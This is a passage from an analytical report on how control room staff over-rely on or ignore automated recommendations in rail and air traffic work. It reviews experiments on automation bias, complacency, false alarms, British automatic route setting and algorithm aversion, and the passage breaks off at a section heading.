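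In eight scenarios, a tool recommended either one route or three and displayed their details at once. The reliable version with a single recommendation picked the best route for four flights and the second best for the fifth. The unreliable version picked only the second or third best. The researchers also varied workload through two side tasks, reporting crowded airspace and sorting messages, which each needed four responses in quiet scenarios and ten in busy ones. Half the participants saw three extra slides explaining when the tool would be reliable. Two other scenarios had no recommendations, to show how well people did alone.

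Participants scored higher with the reliable tool and lower when busy (both p < .001). The two effects compounded each other (p = .018), and scores were lowest when the tool was unreliable and the workload was high. In quiet scenarios people had time to look beyond a poor recommendation, but in busy ones they often did not. The extra slides made no difference in quiet scenarios, but in busy ones people who had seen them scored higher (p = .010).

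The slides also changed how selectively people said they relied on the tool. Participants rated their reliance from 1 to 10 after each flight. Those who had seen the slides gave clearly higher ratings for the reliable version, while the others gave both versions similar ratings, which is the poor resolution that Lee and See describe.

Woroch and colleagues found that a single recommendation led to higher scores than three when the tool was reliable (p = .039). They found no significant difference when it was unreliable (p = .264), although they conclude that three are better in that case.

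Participants' self-reports show again why behaviour needs to be measured separately. Ratings of reliance taken after each flight were almost identical in quiet and busy scenarios, at 5.14 and 5.16. At the end of the experiment, however, participants rated their likelihood of using a recommendation at 4.75 when not busy and 6.63 when busy. Either they remembered the difference as larger than it was, or the two questions measured different things.

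The design is worth copying because the researchers knew the rank of every recommendation, varied workload separately from reliability and included scenarios without the tool. Anyone who repeats it should also report how often participants accepted each kind of recommendation and ask for each participant's own choice first. Woroch and colleagues report total scores and self-rated reliance but not acceptance rates, so readers cannot calculate the two error rates. They also did not collect participants' own choices, so readers cannot tell whether a second-best route, which the design counts as unreliable, was still better than the one a novice would have chosen alone.

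Studies should also include working traffic managers, because experienced staff have their own solutions to fall back on and may reject good recommendations that novices would accept. Woroch and Zingale (2019) ran a follow-up in *Traffic Flow Management (TFM) Tools*, but the eight additional participants were also novices.

### Do people and tools do better together?

The two error rates also determine whether adding a person improves on the tool alone. Let *q* be the share of good recommendations, *o* the over-reliance rate and *u* the under-use rate. The share of cases in which the person ends up with the better of the two plans is

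$$q(1 - u) + (1 - q)(1 - o)$$

Room A gets the better plan in 80% of cases and room B in 55%. Without the tool, controllers in either room would have had the better plan in only 20%, so both gain a great deal from it. But a room that accepted every recommendation would also reach 80%. Room A's careful checking does no better than that because it rejected 35 good recommendations as well as 35 bad ones.

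Matching the acceptance rate to the tool's reliability does not help either. Woroch and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Wiegmann in which some participants agreed with a tool about as often as it was said to be right, for example 80% of the time. In the imaginary control rooms, accepting a random 80% of recommendations would give the better plan in only 68% of cases.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024), a large review of experiments, found a similar pattern. It distinguishes augmentation, where a person with AI does better than the person alone, from synergy, where the pair does better than either alone. Across 370 results from 106 experiments, pairs scored 0.64 higher than people alone but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two did better alone, as reported in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). Both figures are in Hedges' *g*, the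 difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores.

The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. Combining them produced a gain of 0.46 over the person alone when the person was better, but a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone when the AI was better. One plausible reason is that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising bad advice about it.

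Another possible reason comes from counting the four outcomes. Suppose room A's supplier improves the tool until 190 of its 200 recommendations are good. Controllers who accepted every recommendation would make ten mistakes. Controllers who rejected all ten bad ones would still do worse than that if they also rejected more than ten good ones. As the tool improves, it takes fewer mistaken rejections for people to do worse than if they had accepted everything.

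Vaccaro and colleagues found losses in decision tasks, which are closest to control room work, and gains in tasks that involved creating content. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the overall loss in their review disappeared when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. However, a much larger update by the same team, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), suggests that newer AI has not solved the problem. Across 1,955 comparisons with people working alone, it finds an average gain of 0.53 when people work with AI. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, pairs fell short of the better partner by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52).

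Results differed very widely between experiments, and the experiments covered many kinds of task, so these averages cannot predict the result in a particular control room. Counting successes also ignores how much each one matters. Room A's checking would be well worth the effort if each bad recommendation it caught would have stranded an aircraft and each good one it rejected would have saved a minute.

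A trial in a control room should score the controllers alone, the tool alone and the two together on the same set of disruptions. The tool's solo score will usually have to come from a simulator, since few operators would let it run a disrupted service unsupervised. Without that score, a trial can show that the tool helps, but not how much of its benefit the controllers fail to use.

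## Finding out why bad recommendations are accepted

In the imaginary example, room B accepted 30 of its 40 bad recommendations, but we can't tell why from the count alone. Some controllers may have seen signs of trouble and given more weight to the tool's answer, while others may never have looked. A manager needs to know which happened, because reminding controllers to weigh the evidence won't help much if they have stopped looking for it.

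### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias means using the tool's output instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. Complacency means looking less often at what the automation is doing, or at the raw information that would reveal a fault. Complacency can build up over hours in which nobody has to decide anything, whereas automation bias appears when someone makes a decision.

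A train dispatcher whose tool normally lists every conflict may gradually stop scanning the track diagram, which is complacency. If the tool then proposes turning a train back at a station where the points are out of use, and the dispatcher accepts on the assumption that the tool has checked, that is automation bias. The two often occur together and can be hard to tell apart.

Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, distinguishes two kinds of error. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the tool did not detect it. In a commission error, they follow a wrong instruction without checking it or despite contradictory information. Only commission errors appear in a tool's acceptance log, because when the tool overlooks a conflict, there is no recommendation to accept. The over-reliance rate can therefore look very low even in a control room where staff miss every conflict the tool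 overlooks.

### Eighty students and a monitoring aid

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people doing the same simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. According to Skitka's NASA report, 80 undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. The flights contained 100 of these map and gauge events. Half the students also had an aid that announced events and gave instructions.

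The aid failed on twelve events. It gave no prompt for six, and for the other six it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always accurate, so anyone who noticed a contradiction knew the aid was wrong.

| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
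|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 events on which the aid failed | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The middle row follows by subtraction from the other two. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. About 23% of them followed all six, and only one followed none.

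The aid raised the total score because students using it gave about eleven more correct responses on ordinary events and about six fewer on the failures. The abstract of the 1999 article suggests that people without the aid did better, which is true of the twelve failures but not of the total in the NASA report. If the students' behaviour stayed the same, the aid would no longer raise the total score once it failed on about one event in five. In practice, people would probably become warier of a tool that failed so often.

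The students did not overrate the aid, either. Its instructions were right 94% of the time, and the students put the figure at about 82%, yet they still followed two-thirds of the wrong ones. A campaign to lower their trust would have tried to correct an overestimate they hadn't made.

The participants were students earning course credit, with nothing at stake. But inattention alone is unlikely to explain the result, because students in the comparison group, who didn't have the aid, noticed nearly all the same events.

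### Air traffic controllers with an aid that fails

Experienced, fully qualified air traffic controllers have shown a similar pattern in simulations where pilots choose their own routes. An aid that warned of conflicts between aircraft improved the controllers' performance and reduced their workload while it was reliable. When it was inaccurate, they were better at detecting a particular conflict without it.

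Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, likewise found that controllers did significantly worse on their main task when the aid was imperfect. An aid that missed conflicts tended to do more harm than one that raised false alarms, though this trend was marginal. The controllers' trust ratings did not differ, which is another reason not to look for this problem with a trust questionnaire. Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, found that people using an aid to detect conflicts were more accurate than people working by hand when the aid was right, but made more errors when it was wrong.

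An imperfect aid usually does not do more harm than good. In *Separation Management*, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) pooled 34 comparisons from 12 experiments for the Federal Aviation Administration. They estimated that an aid began to improve performance at a reliability of about 65% (95% confidence interval 39% to 72%). Only two of the 12 experiments found any net harm. Both came from the same research group, and without them Rein and colleagues could not have calculated a break-even point.

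One of the twelve experiments tested certified controllers. An aid that missed a third of the conflicts but never raised a false alarm barely improved their performance (0.07 standard deviations). An aid that caught every conflict, though a quarter of its alerts were false, improved it by 0.49 standard deviations.

These averages combine good and bad advice, but the harm is concentrated in the cases where the aid is wrong. A disruption tool's errors may also cluster. A tool that is right 95% of the time over a year of ordinary delays could be wrong in a third of cases on the one afternoon when the repair estimate is a guess, which is also when a bad plan does the most harm.

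### From a good record to a bad acceptance

Staff often accept a bad recommendation after a long run of good ones. A dispatcher who has checked 200 plans and found two faults has learned that checking seldom finds anything. Rare faults are also hard to notice. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) lists poor detection of unexpected, infrequent events among controllers' known vulnerabilities, along with a tendency to perceive what they expect. Improving a tool makes its remaining faults rarer and less expected, so staff may catch a smaller share of them.

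When people monitor less, their attention moves to other work, which can improve their performance. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) compared three aids for a supervisory task and found that people did better with them than under manual control, on both the main task and a secondary one. But Skitka's students tracked the moving target no better with the aid than without it and said they had worked just as hard, so people can evidently give up monitoring without doing better at other tasks.

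A controller whose attention has been elsewhere also knows too little about the situation to notice a bad recommendation. The South American controllers could call the diverting aircraft back because they already knew the crew's hours and the evening's other flights. Someone who had relied on a tool to keep track of these things would see nothing wrong with diverting, and over the years might lose the skill to spot such mistakes.

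Even people with an opinion of their own drift towards the tool's. Psychologists call this anchoring: a number or an option that someone has just seen pulls the final judgment towards it. They measure it by the weight of advice,

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final judgment} - \text{first judgment}}{\text{advice} - \text{first judgment}}$$

which is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it completely. A rail incident controller who expects a repair to take 120 minutes, sees a forecast of 60 and plans for 90 has given the forecast a weight of 0.5. This is a sensible compromise if the two estimates are independent and equally good. It is a bad one if the controller has just spoken to the repair crew and the tool is using a historical average.

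*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured anchoring in 28 trained pathology experts. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI estimate on view. The AI estimate influenced their final answers almost as much as their own first estimates did. According to research cited in the paper, people usually move only about 30% of the way towards advice. The experts' answers improved overall, but in about 7% of cases they replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

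Disagreeing with a tool also takes work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort, or if they already had a favourable view of AI. On many control room screens, accepting a plan probably takes one click, while changing it means filling in several fields. A heavy workload makes disagreeing even harder, which may be why the army aviators tested by Ranes and colleagues followed more prompts when they were busy.

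A second person may not catch a bad recommendation, because each person may assume that the other, or the software, has checked it. In a separate experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely to miss events that the automation had missed and to follow its wrong instructions.

Holding people accountable for the result has a less certain effect. Mosier, Skitka and Heers made some airline pilots formally accountable for their performance in a simulator, and it made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, checked the automation against other information more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this link only after the experiment, and it may mean that careful pilots feel more accountable.

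### Experts, training and the newer studies

In 2010 Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research and concluded that experts show both complacency and automation bias, that practice alone doesn't remove complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

In an experiment with two-person crews, training about automation bias and the errors it causes reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A plausible reason is that an instruction on the screen can remind a trained person to check it, but nothing on the screen prompts anyone to look when the tool misses a problem.

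Recent studies also suggest that expertise protects people more than the early experiments implied. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) identified nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited paid online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on work that suited them. There was some evidence of bias in experts doing realistic tasks, but it was much weaker.

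In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 9.0% of 1,592 members of the US public switched to a wrong answer on a decision aid's advice, compared with 3.9% of cadets at the West Point military academy. Both groups rejected good advice more often than they accepted bad advice. The 9.0% is 143 people out of the whole sample, which appears to include those who received good advice, so the share of bad advice that people followed would be higher. Comparing these figures directly with the 65% for Skitka's students would therefore exaggerate the difference.

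Among the pathologists, too, those with more experience and more confidence in their unaided judgment relied less on the AI, but those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more. A controller's apparent confidence is therefore poor evidence that they have checked the recommendation.

Studies over three decades and with very different machines have found that people, including experts, make more errors when an aid is wrong than they would without it. How often this happens is much less certain. The pathologists and cadets each judged a fixed case with advice, so they could make commission errors but had nothing to monitor. The experiments with working controllers are now well over a decade old and used aids that warn of conflicts. None of these figures can be used as the over-reliance rate for a controller who has to accept or reject a whole new timetable.

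### Does a short deadline make it worse?

The experiments don't support the idea that, as a general rule, time pressure makes people more likely to accept bad recommendations. Many people who run control rooms would assume it does, and the theory is reasonable, since a deadline adds to the mental load, checking takes time, and the tool's answer is already there.

Rosbach and colleagues imposed a time limit for half of the images. Under the limit, the experts relied on the AI more, and their answers moved further towards its estimate. They did not abandon correct answers for wrong ones any more often, but when they did, their final answers were further from the truth. A control room that counted only how often bad recommendations were accepted would miss this increase in the size of the errors.

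Rieger and Manzey (2020) studied decisions closer to the one-minute decisions of a signaller. In two laboratory experiments, people searched X-ray images of luggage by themselves or with an aid of high or low reliability, and in the hardest condition they had 4.5 seconds per image. *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* reports that time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment. If haste had made people defer to the highly reliable aid, their results should have improved, because the aid was better than they were. People with the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. The aid offset some of the harm from time pressure, but only when its advice came after people had made their own assessment.

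Other results also conflict. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment by Rice in which people depended more on automation under time pressure, but read Rieger and Manzey's results as showing less reliance under the same condition. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) called people's response to AI assistance under time pressure an open question. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, treat time pressure as something that can make people use an aid less accurately. This description seems better because it allows for hurried people who reject good advice.

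Part of the disagreement may arise because people in a hurry do whatever is quickest. A signaller who has to open another window to see the recommendation will probably skip it and do what worked last time. If the recommendation is already on the main screen beside an accept button, accepting it is faster than checking it. The same deadline could therefore cause under-use in one control room and over-reliance in another. This is a guess, but researchers could easily test it in a simulator by moving the button.

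It also helps to distinguish deadlines from workload. The traffic flow experiment with novices, for example, varied the workload but not the deadline. Extra tasks draw people's eyes away from the information, whereas a deadline limits how long they can look at it. If a manager blames "time pressure" when staff accept bad recommendations, giving them another two minutes may not help, because they will spend the extra time on the telephone.

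### Signs in the control room

Managers tend to notice first how quickly a recommendation was accepted. A controller who takes four seconds to accept a plan that retimes fourteen trains cannot have read it. That need not be an error, because an experienced controller may have recognised the situation and settled on the same plan before it appeared. Recording the controllers' own plans in a sample of cases would show how often this happens.

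Another sign is that the controller never opens the details, looks up the crew's hours or rings the depot before accepting. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, studied how people searched an image as well as what they decided. A control room can do something similar by logging which screens staff open before they accept. The log won't record a glance at the wall display or a question to a colleague, so someone also has to observe the room for a few shifts.

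Looking at the queries also helps to separate two explanations of commission errors that Skitka set out to test. People may act on the tool's advice without seeking other information, or they may see it and discount it. In the first case, putting the crew's remaining hours next to the recommendation may help. In the second, the hours were already visible, and more information could make matters worse, since some explanations make people more willing to accept bad advice.

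The most telling sign of over-reliance is an acceptance rate that stays the same in ordinary and unusual cases. Suppose staff accepted 348 of 400 recommendations during routine delays and 52 of 60 while a line was blocked, or about 87% in both cases. A panel then judges that 5% of the routine recommendations were bad, compared with 30% (18 of 60) of those made during blockages. Even if staff accepted all 42 good recommendations during blockages, they must also have accepted at least 10 of the 18 bad ones, which gives a minimum over-reliance rate of about 56%. This calculation requires an estimate of how many recommendations were bad, but the panel doesn't have to judge each accepted one.

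Omission errors have to be found differently because the log contains no recommendation to examine. An evaluator can list the problems that the tool failed to flag and measure how long staff took to notice each one. The evaluator then needs to compare those times with a baseline from before the tool was introduced or from shifts without it. The aided students missed an average of 2.44 events out of six, which would be hard to interpret without knowing that the unaided students missed 0.18.

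Interviews are a weak substitute for these records. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots describing their decisions were likely to "remember" cues they had expected to see but that had not been there. Similarly, a controller may sincerely report having checked platform availability without having done so.

### Is "complacency" just good use of attention?

"Complacency" sounds like an accusation, and some researchers think it is an unfair one. Neville Moray, the psychologist who reviewed the trust questionnaire for air traffic controllers, argued that missing a failure does not prove that someone was monitoring badly. Because attention is limited, a person may rightly check a very reliable system only occasionally and spend the time saved on things that fail more often. That person will sometimes miss a failure despite monitoring correctly. Calling them complacent would require showing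 that they checked less often than an ideal monitor would have.

A small calculation shows the force of this. Suppose that checking a recommendation takes a minute, which adds a minute of delay somewhere else, and that a check catches 80% of bad recommendations. If *p* is the chance that the recommendation is bad and *L* the delay in minutes that a bad one would cause, checking is worthwhile when

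$$0.8 \, p \, L > 1$$

If a tool is wrong in 2% of cases, checking its recommendation is worthwhile only when *L* exceeds about 63 minutes. Dispatchers are therefore right to accept small retimings without checking them, and a manager who requires them to check every one will make the service slightly worse.

But by the same formula, when a line is blocked and the tool is wrong in 20% of cases, checking is worthwhile if a bad plan would lose more than about six minutes, and during a disruption nearly every bad plan does. If people allocate attention sensibly, they should check much more as the tool becomes less reliable or the stakes rise. The evidence that people do this is weak. In Ranes and colleagues' study, aviators used the automation about as much at 70% reliability as at 90%. In Skitka's study, students thought the aid was wrong almost a fifth of the time and had infallible gauges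 on the same screen, but still followed most of its wrong instructions.

Nothing bad happened to the students when they were wrong, so it may have been reasonable for them not to bother even glancing at the gauges. That is a reason not to draw conclusions about their character, and another reason to run these experiments with people who have something to lose. But if it is reasonable for each controller to check only occasionally, bad plans will get through at a predictable rate, and the manager has to decide whether the service can tolerate that rate or needs another way to catch them. Telling staff to be more vigilant doesn't reduce the effort of checking. Putting the crew's hours beside the recommendation, or marking the cases in which the forecast rests on a guess, makes checking easier and helps staff decide when to do it.

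## Finding out why good recommendations are ignored

British signalling centres are the best-documented case of skilled staff working around their own automation. They have had automatic route setting (ARS) since the late 1980s, so the signallers in the studies had used it for years. ARS acts unless the signaller stops it, so it is not quite a recommendation tool. Signallers therefore have to make an effort to ignore it, which observers can see.

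### What automatic route setting does

ARS recognises each train as it enters the area, looks it up in the timetable and sets the signals and points for its planned path. When two trains need the same junction, ARS compares their delays, applies weights that engineers programmed for that location, and decides which goes first. An older safety system, the interlocking, runs underneath ARS and blocks conflicting routes, so a poor choice by ARS delays trains but should not endanger anyone.

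The screen doesn't show which route ARS will set next. A signaller can type a query about a train, but ARS repeats its calculation every ten seconds, so the answer may be out of date before the route is set. *Appropriate automation of rail signalling systems* (Balfe, 2010) draws on interviews with eight signallers and two former signallers with more than 80 years' experience between them, and on eight long videos from 1999 of signallers explaining their work. The signallers said they could overrule ARS by setting a route before it did, taking one train out of its control, or turning it off for part of the area.

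Most of them preferred a fourth method, placing a "reminder" on a signal. Reminders exist for safety, for example to keep trains away from people working on the track, but they also stop ARS from using the signal. One signaller worried that colleagues who lift reminders all day to let trains through may, out of habit, lift one that is protecting somebody.

Switching ARS off completely is rare and happens mostly in extreme disruption. Golightly and Dadashi point out that doing so can make the service unworkable where managers have sized the workstation or planned the timetable assuming ARS is running. One of Balfe's interviewees doubted that a single person could run the area by hand at the height of the peak.

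In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson measured what signallers lose when they work without automation. Six signallers from a large London centre worked the same half-hour of timetable three times in a simulator, once by hand, once with ARS, and once with a simpler aid that repeats fixed routes. After 15 minutes, the researchers closed a platform at a busy station. The simulator scored each run against the timetable, and the signallers rated their workload from 1 to 9 every two minutes.

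| | By hand | Fixed routes | ARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 75.2% | 81.8% | 84.8% |
| Workload before the closure | 4.40 | 3.31 | 1.77 |
| Workload after the closure | 5.52 | 4.37 | 3.69 |

Both forms of automation scored better than manual work, and the difference between them was too small to be statistically significant with six people. Participants in the simulator found a closed platform easier to handle with ARS than without it, although several of their colleagues had said in interviews that ARS makes disruption harder. Workload rose most steeply with ARS, from almost nothing to moderately busy within minutes, and I suspect that people remember the jump better than the level. However, one closed platform is a mild disruption. Each score also covers the whole half-hour, so we can't tell from the experiment whether ARS still improved the service once the platform had closed.

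### Who intervenes, and what they believe about the machine

*Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018) examined why some signallers step in so much more than others. The researchers observed 21 signallers, three of them twice, at eight workstations in four centres. Each session lasted 90 minutes in the late afternoon, and the researchers recorded what the signaller was doing every five seconds. All the signallers had worked with ARS for at least five years. Signallers at the same workstation, at the same hour and with nearly the same trains, behaved very differently. Across the whole group, the share of time spent intervening averaged 9% and ranged from 1% to 19%. Only one signaller worked without ARS.

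Each signaller then rated 19 statements about ARS. They all agreed that it performs well in normal running and strongly disagreed that it does so in disturbed conditions. The researchers compared the eight who intervened least, relative to others at their desk, with the five who intervened most. The frequent interveners were less likely to say that they understood how ARS works or why it makes its decisions. They were also less likely to say that it gives information about what it is going to do, or that they could rely on it to function properly. They found it less predictable and trusted it less overall. The two groups did not differ in how competent they thought it was.

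Balfe and colleagues go beyond their data in concluding that understanding and feedback may matter more in real, safety-critical systems than the reliability and competence that laboratory studies emphasise. Everyone in the study used broadly the same system, so its competence could hardly explain differences between people. A worse ARS might well have put all of them off. The comparison also involved only 13 people, and cause could run the other way, since a signaller who keeps overruling ARS has fewer chances to learn what it would have done. If the researchers tested all 19 statements in each of their three groupings, chance alone would have produced about three significant differences. They found nine, so the overall pattern is probably real, but any single difference could be due to chance.

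The interviews support the same pattern. Predictability was the most common theme, with 53 comments from 12 people. "It's predictably unpredictable," one person said. Some reasoned that a computer must be consistent and that they were missing something, but they still couldn't predict what it would do.

One signaller out of the ten interviewees praised ARS without reservation. He worked at the centre with the least advanced version, which followed the timetable and could not resolve conflicts because the money had run out before that was programmed. He could predict what it would do next. One opinion is weak evidence, but it suggests that adding more advanced conflict resolution may make signallers somewhat less willing to accept ARS, unless the display also improves.

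### Too many warnings

People may also stop responding to a tool because it keeps raising problems that turn out not to exist. This can happen even with an accurate tool if real problems are rare. Let *b* be the share of situations that contain a real conflict, *h* the share of real conflicts that the tool flags, and *f* the share of harmless situations that it flags by mistake. The share of warnings that are right is

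$$\frac{bh}{bh + (1-b)f}$$

If 2% of situations contain a conflict, and the tool catches 95% of them but also flags 5% of the harmless ones, only 28% of its warnings are correct. A dispatcher who says the warnings are usually wrong is therefore right, even though the supplier can truthfully call the tool 95% accurate.

*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025) cites several experiments in which false alarms damaged performance and trust more than misses did, and one in which the two did similar harm when both were easy to spot. Test pilots who tried a collision avoidance system said its false alarm rate affected their trust in it. But Rovira and Parasuraman found that misses tended to do more harm than false alarms among the air traffic controllers they tested.

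The best evidence from live work comes from *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens et al., 2009), which examined nearly 500 conflict alerts at American en route centres, 45% of them false. Centres with more false alerts also had more unanswered alerts, but the unanswered alerts were not the true ones, and controllers at those centres did not respond more slowly. They had often turned the aircraft before the alert sounded. An evaluator who counted only unanswered alerts would have recorded under-use where controllers were doing their job well.

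### Mistakes a person would not make

People judge a machine partly by whether they can imagine making the same mistake. In Müller's experiments, participants watched sequences of ten images of people near railway tracks. Red highlights marked everyone an AI had supposedly detected, but the researcher had placed the highlights by hand. The "AI" missed somebody who was hard to see in some sequences and somebody in plain view in others. Each of the three experiments had 33 participants from a university pool, who rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100.

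In the first experiment, the average rating was 95 for perfect detection, 66 for plausible misses and 54 for implausible ones. People therefore deducted 29 points for missing someone at all, and only 12 more when the miss was implausible. The second experiment replaced the implausible misses with false alarms, such as a highlighted safety vest, which scored 79, compared with 65 for misses. That gap disappeared when the missed person was well away from the train and off the tracks.

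The person's position affected the rating most. When the AI missed a partly hidden person on the tracks right in front of the train, the rating fell to 36, compared with 82 for someone far away and to the side. Participants marked the AI down for failing to judge danger, even though the instructions had stated that it could not do this and only had to find people. Something similar may happen when a rescheduling tool that has no information about crews proposes a plan that leaves a train without a driver, and the controller concludes that the tool can't reschedule trains either.

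A few implausible misses also had a disproportionate effect on participants' overall ratings. Participants gave sequences with such misses an average of 69 when they rated the ten images one by one, but 54 when they rated the same sequences as a whole.

The participants were students and members of the public rating pictures, and none of them had to decide whether to use the system. Still, signallers describe similar problems with ARS. It can give priority to a train that has broken down or has nowhere to go, and hold several others behind it without showing which train it is waiting for. Signallers call it "deaf and dumb". In one video, a signaller cleared the queue by removing the stuck train from ARS. Even a trainee would know not to wait for a train that can't move, and a signaller who has seen ARS do this a few times may reasonably start to question its decisions that look normal.

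### What the plan leaves out

Controllers reject many recommendations because they know something that isn't in the tool's data. Golightly and Dadashi list this among the common problems with automated planning: the software uses only some of the cues that a person would, and the person has to repair the result.

Balfe's interviews contain many examples. If the planning office leaves one code out of a train's timetable entry, ARS does not recognise the train. One signaller found that the timetable routed a train through a stretch of line that engineers had closed for work. ARS did not account for temporary speed restrictions. It could let a late, heavy freight train cross in front of several fast passenger trains because lateness raised the freight train's priority. The weights in ARS also predated the punctuality measure that signallers were working to, under which a train had to reach each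 destination less than five minutes late to avoid a penalty.

These faults lasted because correcting them was nobody's job or cost too much. Planners received no formal reports from the signalling centres and heard about a bad entry only when somebody traced a delay back to them. Changes to the programming needed extensive testing and, in one signaller's words, "big money". Signallers learned where the faults occurred and put reminders there, which is good calibration but also hides the faults from the people who could fix them.

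### Who gets the blame

The evidence from ARS suggests that fear of blame can discourage staff from overruling a machine. Managers often suspect, plausibly, that staff reject recommendations because they fear having to answer for the machine's mistakes. With ARS, the risk of blame came from stepping in. British practice attributed a delay to whoever had caused it, so a signaller who overruled ARS and delayed a train took the blame, while a delay that ARS caused on its own did not count against him. "It's better not to step in," one said, even when ARS was about to make what he called a stupid move. Some interviewees complained of this attitude among their colleagues, and most held themselves responsible for running the trains.

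Blame can push people either way, depending on how the organisation assigns it. If controllers can follow the standing plan without explanation but have to meet the manager after following an unusual recommendation, the same wish to protect themselves would lead them to under-use recommendations. I know of no field study that measures how often this happens. But the ARS interviews show that staff know the attribution rules well and act on them, which is reason enough to look at those rules before blaming anyone's attitude.

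### Tools that come out only in an emergency

ARS includes contingency plans, which reroute all the trains in an area around a blockage. Although these plans are the part of the system most obviously meant for disruption, none of the signallers seems ever to have used one. Most did not know which plans existed, and somebody dealing with a blocked line has no time to read a manual. The plans also fitted actual disruptions badly. A former signaller explained that if he lost the use of one crossover, the plan would close the whole line, including the part trains could still use.

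Golightly and Dadashi quote a principle from the design of emergency information systems: people won't use a technology in an emergency if they don't use it the rest of the time, because it will be unfamiliar. They describe the railway evidence for this as anecdotal. The contingency plans fit the principle but can't confirm it, because they were also too rigid.

Lack of practice affects the everyday part of ARS too. The nine-week course for new signallers did not cover it, and signallers transferring to a centre with ARS had to learn their workstation without it. In Edinburgh, signallers at first preferred to work without ARS, until managers insisted that they leave it on. They grew more skilled with it and came to prefer it. However, the programming and the timetable data improved over the same period, so the managers' insistence may be only part of the reason. It would probably not have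 had the same result if the data had still been bad.

### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

Controllers may also reject a sound plan because it isn't how they would have solved the problem. Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested this with 16 air traffic controllers in *Strategic Conformance* (2016). The controllers first resolved a set of conflicts between aircraft in a simulator. Later they were given the same conflicts, disguised by rotating the airspace and changing the names, along with suggestions that appeared to come from an automated aid. Each suggestion was actually a replay of either the controller's own earlier solution or a colleague's different one.

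Controllers accepted suggestions in their own style more often, rated them more highly and responded to them faster. But they still rejected about a quarter of their own solutions.

Prejudice against machines may explain some of this, but controllers may also simply be inconsistent. Many conflicts have several safe solutions, and a controller may turn the left-hand aircraft one month and the other one the next for no particular reason. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to present the same replay to some controllers as a colleague's idea and to others as a machine's.

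Either way, the result limits the acceptance rate a supplier can expect. Even a tool that copied each of these controllers perfectly would have had only about 75% of its suggestions accepted. Rejecting a suggestion does little harm when the controller's plan and the tool's are equally good, so a control room that sees this pattern may not need to fix anything. The MAHALO project later took up the same idea with machine-learned advice.

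### Do people simply dislike algorithms?

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five experiments and called what they found "algorithm aversion". Participants had to forecast, for example, how well business students would do, or how American states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. They could stake their bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's, usually their own. Those who had first watched the model make forecasts, errors included, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the person. They were less forgiving of the model's mistakes than of their own.

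In a 2018 follow-up, the same researchers let some participants adjust the model's forecasts. About three-quarters chose the model when they could change its output a little, compared with about a third when they had to take it as it stood. How much they could change made hardly any difference to this choice. Participants who could adjust the forecasts also forecast better, because making limited changes to a good model's output did less harm than abandoning the model.

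Signallers had little of this freedom. They could stop ARS but had few ways to direct it, and Balfe and colleagues later made the ability to direct the automation one of their design principles. A rescheduling tool that lets a dispatcher hold one train and then recalculates the rest would come much closer to what the experiments tested.

Aversion isn't the general rule, however. In *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore gave people identical advice but told some it came from an algorithm and others it came from people. In most of their experiments, lay participants gave the advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. National security professionals who made forecasts for a living gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

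These findings can be reconciled, because Dietvorst and colleagues' participants rejected the model after seeing it make mistakes, whereas Logg and colleagues' participants mostly had no record of errors to judge by. People also seem more willing to use an algorithm when the alternative is a stranger's opinion than when it is their own. Controllers are experts with their own plans, and they see the tool's failures first-hand, so they probably behave more like Dietvorst and colleagues' participants. But forecasting one number in an online survey is very different from dispatching trains, and a manager who attributes every rejection to "algorithm aversion" will stop looking for other causes, such as the missing timetable codes.

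### Telling the causes apart

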